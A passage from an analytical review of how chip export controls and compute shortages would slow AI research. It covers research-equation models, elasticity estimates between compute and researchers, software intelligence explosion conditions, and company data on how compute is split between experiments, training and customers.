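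On these assumptions, a plateau shortens the delay caused by a chip shortage by about a third when people do the research, but does not shorten it when research is fully automated. Both results hold only if better algorithms still raise capability.

### If progress feeds on itself

AI researchers create a feedback loop, since better algorithms let a country run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. A weak loop speeds up progress but leaves the delay formula intact. A strong enough loop makes progress accelerate without any new chips, which Whitfill and Wu call a software-only intelligence explosion. With chips fixed, and an AI system that can replace human researchers completely, their model produces runaway growth when

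- φ > 1, if σ is below 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1
- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1

When σ is below 1, the fixed number of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Runaway growth would then require discoveries to get easier as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause runaway growth. When σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the conditions for runaway growth are much easier to meet.

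Under full automation, σ still helps determine whether there is an explosion for a chip cut to delay, though it doesn't change how much the cut slows research at a given moment.

Researchers disagree about whether the loop could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that it could overcome diminishing returns, and that the first systems to automate AI development fully might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed supply of chips. It acknowledges that a fixed supply limits how many experiments can run in parallel and that each new generation of models could take months to train. It argues that both obstacles could plausibly be overcome, partly because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past. Forethought's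 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls the shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections, but not a convincing one. Cunningham and colleagues, on a back-of-the-envelope calculation, think the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

If runaway growth is possible, a chip cut instead multiplies the whole time needed to reach it by d^λ, because with the number of chips fixed, every step takes d^λ times as long. A fivefold cut would stretch a three-month process to 15 months if λ = 1, and to between 10 and 11 months if λ = 0.78.

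The slowdown is smaller if the country's chip supply keeps growing. If the supply multiplies by 3.3 a year and λ = 1, the three-month process takes about 10 months, and a process that would have taken a year takes about 2.1 years. The delay can never exceed the 16 months of the steady-growth case. But a lead of several months could matter far more during such a process than in ordinary times, because the country with more chips would be improving its systems at an accelerating rate throughout.

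### If controls slow the growth of chips

Export controls may also work by slowing the growth of a rival's chip stock, which does more damage in the long run than a one-off cut. If a rival's chips double every year while its competitor's grow 3.3-fold, and compute is the only research input, the rival falls another five months behind each year. After three years the delay is about 15 months, nearly as long as a one-off fivefold cut would eventually cause, and it keeps growing.

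Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast on this kind of slowdown. They used a version of the research equation with L left out, so that experiment compute alone drives algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^φ × E^λ

Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time a human takes, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. Between 2019 and 2025 the 50 per cent time horizon doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's total R&D compute also grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. In the long run, its growth rate is then proportional to

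growth of C + [λ/(1 − φ)] × growth of E

If training compute and experiment compute both grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, because slower compute growth leads to both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic progress.

They then used OpenAI's own plans for compute spending, as reported by the news site The Information. In these plans, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. The first system with a 50 per cent time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033, rather than 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 per cent reliability, a one-month time horizon arrives seven years later than on the trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the period of slow growth.

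These delays are much longer than the 9 or 16 months from a one-off cut, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. To check one of these assumptions, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, flattening somewhat at the top. They call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50 per cent reliability grew from two years to seven.

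Leaving out human researchers changes the model's result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour in the Cobb-Douglas form, with its weight of 0.67, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Leaving out AI researchers is more serious. The model assumes that a software-only explosion will not happen, and Whitfill and colleagues say the model would stop being accurate once one began.

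Their formula also applies to a plateau in the size of training runs, although they wrote about OpenAI and not about a country under export controls. They put λ/(1 − φ) at about 0.95, again from the earlier work on OpenAI. If training runs stopped growing and experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, the time horizon would keep growing at almost half its former rate. In this model, all of that remaining progress comes from experiment compute, so a country that could not add chips for experiments would eventually lose almost all of it.

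### Moving chips, running smaller experiments and copying

The estimates so far assume that each country divides its chips in fixed proportions, but a government or company that cared enough about research could shift more chips to it. Suppose half of a country's AI chips serve customers and half are used for research. After a fivefold cut, the country could move every customer-facing chip to research and keep two-fifths of its former research compute instead of one-fifth. The delay would then fall from 9 months to about 5 with human researchers, and from 16 months to about 9 if all inputs are compute.

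A country with fewer chips can move them from serving customers to research only once, and doing so gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in one of their models, where more capable AI raises income and income pays for compute. A state willing to subsidise its laboratories could bear the loss for some time. But the country with more chips can also move them to research, so its rival keeps the benefit only if that country chooses to keep serving customers.

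A plateau frees some chips in both countries, because laboratories no longer need to reserve more for each new training run. How much this helps depends on how large an experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu offer an alternative version of their model in which E stands for the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models:

E = x × (research compute)/(training compute)

Here x reflects how well researchers can predict full-scale results from small trials. If trials at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, x is 1,000.

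In this version, a country that loses four-fifths of its chips and also trains models a fifth as large can run as many relevant experiments as before. It suffers only if it tries to work at its rival's scale, where it can run a fifth as many. If a plateau stops training runs from growing, every new chip that goes into research lets a country run more full-scale experiments, so a shortage of these experiments would ease with time even under export controls. That reduces the long-run value of denying chips, unless the denied country's chip supply also stops growing.

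However, some discoveries may require a minimum scale that a country short of chips can't reach. Josephson thinks hardware controls would slow the search for improvements that only help with a lot of compute, but probably wouldn't halt progress, since other improvements work at any scale. The research equation can't represent this difference because it includes only total experiment compute.

The delay formulas also treat each country as if it made every discovery itself. Archimedes pointed out that ideas spread between countries, and suggested that export controls might even speed up AI progress worldwide, because Chinese laboratories short of chips concentrate on efficiency and publish what they find, which American companies can then use with far more compute. ryan_greenblatt doubted that this could make up for the slower pace of research in China, and Archimedes agreed that the controls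 undoubtedly slow China down.

A rival with fewer chips can limit the delay by copying its competitor's methods. If it can learn and reproduce them within six months, its algorithms need never be much more than six months behind, even where the formula gives 16. The shortage would then lengthen the delay only by slowing the rival's work to test the copied methods and put them into use.

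## Where laboratories' compute goes

How badly a chip shortage hurts research depends partly on how much compute a laboratory was already using for research. Companies rarely publish this, so outsiders rely on leaked investor documents, stock-market filings and the logs of two laboratories that work openly. In every case, final training runs took a small share of the compute used to develop models.

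### Estimates from company accounts

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which means OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. That brings the total to nearly $7 billion, $5 billion of it for R&D.

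Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. GPT-4.5's run was by far the largest. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips running for 125 days at $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $390 million. The estimates for all the final runs total roughly $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending.

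That estimate could be far off. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24 per cent of R&D compute. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share for all final runs would fall to about 8 per cent. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. But none of these errors would make final runs the main expense.

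In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu matched each figure to the models the company released over a 12-month period starting one quarter later, since developers pay for a model before they release it.

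The filings don't give the cost of individual training runs, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of operations:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, about 989 trillion for the Nvidia H800 that Denain and Wu assume both companies used. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.12 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 each. But Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, where they put it at 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

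The analysis used 50,000 random combinations of the values to estimate the combined effect of these uncertainties. Each combination applied the same utilisation rate and the same price to every model, so errors on different models don't cancel out. The central estimates for final training runs were 22.6 per cent of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its training cost is $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $51 million. They put the median at about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, which they find reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7 per cent of the company's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 per cent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That is an underestimate, because the total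 still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high, since its R&D figure includes fees to outside compute providers but not the hardware it owns.

### Two projects measured directly

Two research groups avoided most of this guesswork by counting chip-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the compute used to build Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The project used 8.34 million GPU-hours, and 82.2 per cent of them went to development, meaning failed runs, searches for good settings and trials of different data mixtures.

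| Stage of training | GPU-hours (thousands) | Share used for development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 300 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8,335 | 82.2% |

Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data, and preference optimisation teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Development makes up a smaller share of compute in pretraining than in any other stage because pretraining's final runs are so large.

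The table gives some idea of how a pretraining plateau would affect demand for experiments. If a plateau had made every pretraining experiment pointless, the Olmo team would still have had a use for 59 per cent of its development compute, or 24 per cent if mid-training counts as pretraining.

In an earlier study of models built mainly by pretraining, Morrison and others found that development took only about half the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the added stages, each of which needs its own trials. A shift towards post-training may therefore raise demand for experiments. Their total excludes 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team spent generating training data on a different kind of chip.

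The other measured project is Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time. Kyutai, a laboratory in Paris, built it over nine months and shared its logs of 3,534 training runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the final models took less than 4 per cent of the compute. Failed runs took about 10 per cent, and debugging took most of another 4 per cent. Safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes, took 11 per cent. The remaining 71 per cent went to designing and tuning the model, including directions that Kyutai later dropped.

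Moshi's text model, which was fairly standard, took about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training run. The main speech model was much more novel and took about 40 times as much as its final run. If that is typical, a laboratory looking for a replacement for pretraining would need more experiments per finished model than one refining a known method.

Both projects are small by the standards of leading companies, but their results agree with the company accounts. Denain and Wu warn that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because researchers lose time to crashes, debugging and waiting between jobs. Final runs therefore take a larger share of the operations performed (FLOP) than of the money spent. This would make the gap between development and final runs narrower in FLOP than in spending, although Morrison and colleagues cite it as a reason to think the gap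 is even wider.

### Research against customers

OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's capacity rose from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later.

Much of the increase in compute went to serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts R&D's share at roughly half in 2025, down from about three-quarters in 2024, with inference making up the other half. OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice when demand exceeded its expectations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Spending on R&D compute still rose, from $5 billion to about $8 billion.

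The even split may understate research's share. Jacobs reported in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that leaked accounts put OpenAI's 2025 R&D expenses, including salaries, at $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. If nearly all of the Microsoft money paid for compute, R&D took closer to two-thirds of the $16 billion.

OpenAI also plans to spend more on developing models than on running them in the long run. In early 2026 it forecast $665 billion of spending on training and running models through 2030, of which The Decoder reports that nearly $440 billion was for training. The training figure presumably includes experiments, since the forecast has no other category for them. OpenAI's overall compute plans have since grown, from a $600 billion target given to investors in February to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI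 said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

Anthropic has been moving compute towards research. Its compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the share prospectus figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of the 2026 bill, down from 44 per cent a year before. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That internal use can include ordinary office work, so not all of it is R&D. Anthropic's compute spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

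Anthropic gave up a lot of immediate income to keep chips on research and training. It told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, and that all its work draws on one shared pool of chips. In that half-year it earned $16.3 billion in revenue on $2.4 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent on serving. The next customers in the queue might have paid less than that average, but still enough to make the forgone income large.

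This both supports and weakens the case for denying chips. Anthropic evidently thinks research compute is very valuable. But it also kept research well supplied while customers went short, and a Chinese laboratory short of chips might do the same. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's total supply was growing quickly, so it never had to choose which existing work to stop.

### A forecast for automated research

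The scenario *AI 2027* comes with an estimate of how a leading AI company would divide its compute as AI systems took over its research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, gives these shares:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
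| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean's figure for experiments in 2024 is 4 per cent, whereas Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only a tenth of R&D compute. Most of the difference probably comes from how they classify training runs. Dean counts attempts at the next big model as training runs, while Epoch AI counts only runs that produced a released model.

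In the forecast, running the AI researchers takes only 5 to 10 per cent of compute throughout 2027. Dean thinks the company would gain little from running more of them, because it would have plenty of research labour but too few chips to test its ideas. This in effect assumes a low elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. The 35 per cent figure follows from that assumption, so it can't be evidence that experiments are the bottleneck. Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast".

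Spending has so far exceeded Dean's forecast of $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026. The forecast of how compute would be divided is harder to judge. Dean expected serving customers to use 30 per cent of compute in 2025, but at OpenAI it used about half. The share Anthropic used for customers in early 2026 was close to Dean's forecast of 28 per cent.

If the late-2027 figures proved right, a country under export controls would be much less able to protect its research by taking chips from customers. After a fivefold cut in chips, a laboratory that moved all the remaining ones to research would keep only 23 per cent of its former internal compute, compared with 40 per cent if customers had been using half the chips.

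### What the shares can't show

A laboratory that spends billions on experiments evidently expects them to be worth the money. That is some evidence that they are, especially where the same chips could have earned revenue from customers. But halving a laboratory's compute could slow its progress by less than half if researchers can tell in advance which ideas are promising, because they will drop the weakest ones first. Suppose a laboratory plans ten experiments that each need the same amount of compute, and the best five offer 90 per cent of the expected benefit. With half the compute, it could run those five and lose only 10 per cent of that benefit. If it couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones, it would expect to lose half.

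The shares can't be used as estimates of γ in the research equation either. γ compares experiment compute with the cost of researchers, while these records show how compute is divided among its uses and leave out wages. The compute left over after final runs also doesn't all go to experiments. At OpenAI, some of it goes to synthetic data and models the company never released.

Some of the compute was surely wasted, but it is hard to say how much. At Kyutai, 1,472 runs failed, but only four of them used more than a GPU-year (one chip running for a year). Eliminating every failed run and all debugging would have saved 14 per cent of the compute. Most of it went to a small share of the runs, with 13 per cent of them using 89 per cent of the compute. Those runs may have been essential, or Kyutai might have learnt as much from shorter ones. The logs record how much compute each run used, but not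 what the researchers would have done without it. Successful runs can also be inefficient. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75 per cent of the time, waiting for other chips to finish generating attempts.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company behind the leaders can learn from their publications, from rumours or by distilling their models. It should then be able to skip many failed ideas and put a larger share of its R&D compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu tested this by comparing that share at MiniMax and Z.ai with OpenAI's 9.6 per cent.

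MiniMax fits the prediction at 22.6 per cent, but Z.ai, at 12.3 per cent, is hardly different from OpenAI. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive. The comparison covers only three companies, the error bars are wide, and the answer depends on one doubtful number, the cost of Hailuo 02. Without it, MiniMax looks much like OpenAI. The companies also sell different products, and the figures cover different periods.

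The test can also fail to detect large savings by a follower. A follower that copies good methods may need a smaller final run as well as fewer experiments, and if both shrink, the ratio between them needn't change. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside final runs, roughly 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. But those sums don't show whether the Chinese companies reached similar results for less money or achieved less.

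Moshi is a cleaner comparison because the same laboratory did both the original work and the follow-up. After designing the main speech model, Kyutai adapted it to generate training data. The final run took 10.6 per cent of the adapted version's post-training compute, compared with 0.9 per cent for the original. Kyutai seems to have avoided many experiments because it already knew what worked. However, it had the full code and its own staff's experience, which an outside competitor would usually lack. Even so, it used more than eight times as much compute on development as on the final run.

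## Can researchers substitute for compute?

A lab that lost some of its experiment compute might keep up by hiring more people or choosing its experiments more carefully. How well that would work depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and research labour. Estimates of σ for AI research range from about zero to well above 2, and all rest on limited data or judgement.

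### Reading σ from company budgets

Economists can estimate σ from how buyers respond to prices. Let w be a researcher's wage and r the price of a unit of compute. If a laboratory wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost, the research equation implies that it will choose

E/L = [γ/(1 − γ) × w/r]^σ

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory buys only 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of the budget falls. If σ is 1, it buys ten times as much, and the share stays the same. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much, and the share rises sharply.

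Whitfill and Wu applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data from between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The companies bought far more compute per employee as compute got cheaper, which gave an estimate of σ = 2.58. At that value, researchers and compute would be easy to substitute for each other.

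Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials close to the size of the largest models. Each experiment's price is the price of compute multiplied by the size of those models. Training runs grew so quickly that this price rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of extra thinking can replace an experiment.

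The same data lead to opposite answers because compute took a growing share of research budgets while its price fell by one measure and rose by the other. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace other things, but if it is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

### Weak points in the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions:

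| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but that description fits the 0.89 poorly, because it falls on the other side of 1, where a fixed supply of compute caps how fast research can go. The basic estimate therefore depends heavily on how one prices compute.

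The weakest input is the amount of experiment compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for all four companies in every year. Later spending records contradict this ratio, showing that the rest of OpenAI's R&D in 2024 took about nine times as much compute as final training runs.

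If the true ratio had been nine everywhere, the estimates of σ wouldn't change, because multiplying every figure by the same number only shifts the constant in the regression. A ratio that changed over time would be a bigger problem. The Allen Institute's records suggest that the ratio can change, since development took a much larger share of compute for Olmo 3 than for earlier models. If the four companies also shifted towards experiments as compute got cheaper, the basic estimate of σ is too low.

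The assumption is even more damaging to the second version, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Only headcounts are left to determine it. Algebraically, their σ is the percentage by which headcount falls when wages rise 1 per cent relative to compute prices, for training runs of a given size. An estimate of −0.10 means headcount rose slightly. This is very weak evidence about whether researchers can do without experiments, particularly since the headcounts include sales and office staff.

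Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the basic version were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed σ. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10, which seems to favour the second version. But their measure of experiment compute is training compute divided by three, so adding training compute was likely to change the result whichever version was true.

Both versions may also fit DeepSeek poorly, since export controls restricted the chips it could buy.

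### What researchers at AI companies expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. Compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

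Most of the five said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. They estimated that AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster overall, but stressed their uncertainty. The most cautious thought three years of progress would still take two years, slightly below that range. The most optimistic thought 60 years of progress would take three. Another expected three years of progress in about four months but ten years of progress in three or four years, with the speed-up fading as the easier improvements ran out.

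The researchers suggested many ways to get more out of the same chips. AI staff could catch subtle bugs, including experiments that test the wrong question, and stop unpromising runs early. They could also choose projects better or test more ideas on small models. Some work, such as writing better prompts and fine-tuning specialised models, needs little compute. The researchers disagreed about how much all this would help. One expected that using smaller trials wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5 per cent, while another expected a tenfold speed-up.

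Small trials can also mislead. One researcher noted that training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-4. Another said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

These answers imply a rough range for σ. With equal weights on compute and labour and no penalty for working in parallel, 900 times the labour makes research 2 times faster if σ is 0.5, about 20 times faster if σ is 0.93 and 30 times faster if σ is 1. But the researchers were estimating overall progress, part of which comes from growing compute and wouldn't speed up. If half of normal progress comes from algorithms, their range implies algorithmic progress 3 to 39 times faster, which puts σ between about 0.6 and 1.05.

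Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They spoke before reasoning models existed, and about a kind of company nobody had seen.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute could quickly stop AI systems from speeding up their own development. It cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. If AI research works in a similar way, adding labour to a fixed stock of chips soon achieves very little. With equal weights, the highest possible speed-up is

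2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The limit is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 0.83, and there is no limit once σ reaches 1. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson calculates a limit of about 6 for Epoch AI's example. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he finds limits below 10 implausible and doubts that the limit is even as low as 30.

Some of his reasons concern the economic evidence. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Such adjustment would help a country under lasting export controls, since its laboratories would have years to adapt.

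Other reasons depend on AI researchers being better than human ones. Davidson points out that factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times. These reasons apply much less to a country that only has many engineers.

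His remaining reasons apply to any laboratory. AI research can advance by several routes, and a laboratory short of chips can choose the one that needs the least compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

A sceptic can reply that experiments must grow with the largest models, which cancels the saving. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that could be run has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress has not slowed as a result. But a commenter on Forethought's note observed that the number a single company can run needn't have fallen. As its budget grows, a company can keep spending half its training compute on 500 trials, each a thousandth the size of its largest run.

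Another commenter there raised a stronger objection to a low σ. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become so scarce that adding more of the other was useless, yet companies were still paying heavily for both.

Davidson found this compelling evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but much weaker evidence if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less. He guessed that effective labour, adjusted for quality and duplicated work, had grown about tenfold over the past decade. Even with σ at about 0.7, that growth would make experiments scarcer relative to labour without making extra labour useless. So if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, the history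 of AI compute can't rule out Epoch AI's figure.

He settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### A company with one week to work

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* addresses the same question with a thought experiment instead of an equation. It compares companies that have the same total compute, about 10 million chip-years, but different amounts of labour and time. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers, 10 million H100s and a year. SlowCorp has 500 million H100s but only a week, and its 800 researchers are no better than the median at today's leading companies.

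Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. He then imagines AutomatedCorp, which has 200,000 researchers as good as the best in the world and 50 years to work but only 200,000 H100s, so its compute again totals 10 million chip-years. He argues that if going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes such a difference, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should too, because nothing suggests that today's companies have exactly as much labour as they can use. His best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times.

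One reply is that SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because today's research methods suit today's ratio of staff to chips. A company that had always had few people and vast numbers of chips would, for example, have automated much more of its search for good settings. People may also be taking into account the difficulty of finishing a training run in a week, although the thought experiment asks them to ignore it.

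Davidson considered a similar case, in which aliens who think ten times slower than people do AI research. He called it probably the strongest argument against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, but not a decisive one. The aliens would have more chips than they could write experiments for, whereas real researchers keep asking for more compute. Extra labour might therefore help a lot up to about the present level and much less beyond it. It would be a coincidence for the benefit to fall off near the present level, but an observable one.

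SlowCorp is also in the opposite position to a country under export controls, because it has plenty of chips but is short of people and time. Its failure would show that labour matters, but not that labour could make up for a fivefold cut in chips, since a laboratory can need both.

### An experiment on research teams

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Random assignment would avoid the main problem with company records, in which wages, chip prices, staff numbers and model sizes all change together.

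Varying compute alone would show how much a shortage hurts. To find out whether extra people make up for it, the experiment would have to vary staff as well. Suppose some teams get the usual compute and others a fifth of it, and half the teams in each group get twice the staff. With equal weights, the research equation predicts the following gains from doubling the staff:

| σ | Gain with usual compute | Gain with a fifth of the compute |
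|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 9% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 65% |

If extra researchers achieve less when chips are scarce, σ is below 1. If they achieve more, it is above 1.

Such a trial would be hard to run well. Good ideas are rare, so it would need many teams or a long time, and teams that talk to each other would make the comparison less reliable. Ho and Whitfill add that few organisations have the compute for a run large enough to test whether discoveries work in the largest models. They want separate experiments on how well methods carry over from small runs to large ones, but doubt that experiments would settle the whole dispute.

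Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials in 2025, but none seems to have been published by late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between staff, data, experiment compute and running AI systems for research. Disclosure would be cheaper than a trial and would let economists replace the one-third assumption with real figures.

Newer modelling hasn't shown whether thinking can make up for missing experiments. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model. His σ of 0.61 describes how well different research tasks substitute for each other when people do some and AI systems do others.

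### A country with few chips and many researchers

The table adds hiring to the earlier example of a fivefold chip cut, again with equal weights and no penalty for working in parallel. The speeds are percentages of the country's speed before the cut.

| σ | Speed with the same staff | Speed with twice the staff | Staff needed to regain full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 20% | 20% | No number is enough |
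| 0.5 | 33% | 36% | No number is enough |
| 0.83 | 42% | 55% | 11 times |
| 1 | 45% | 63% | 5 times |
| 2.58 | 54% | 92% | 2.2 times |

Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate implies that a large engineering workforce would be a very effective response to export controls. If σ is below about 0.7, which is also the figure for manufacturing, no number of researchers could make up for a fivefold cut in compute. The interviews and Davidson's arguments suggest that σ is between 0.5 and 1, and the lower part of that range seems more likely for a country that can add researchers but can't make them smarter or faster. In that case, hiring would recover some of the lost speed, but probably not most of it.

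The number of researchers needed also depends on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending at OpenAI, whereas the time-horizon forecast by Whitfill and colleagues gives it a weight of about one-third. With a weight of two-thirds, the country would need 25 times as many researchers to offset a fivefold cut in compute, even if σ were 1.

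Headcount also overstates what a country can gain by hiring. In the standard model, enough beginners can always match one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A country's supply of exceptional researchers may matter more than its total supply of engineers. Any advantage from having such researchers would shrink as AI systems took over research, since σ stops affecting the damage from a chip cut once AI does all the research.

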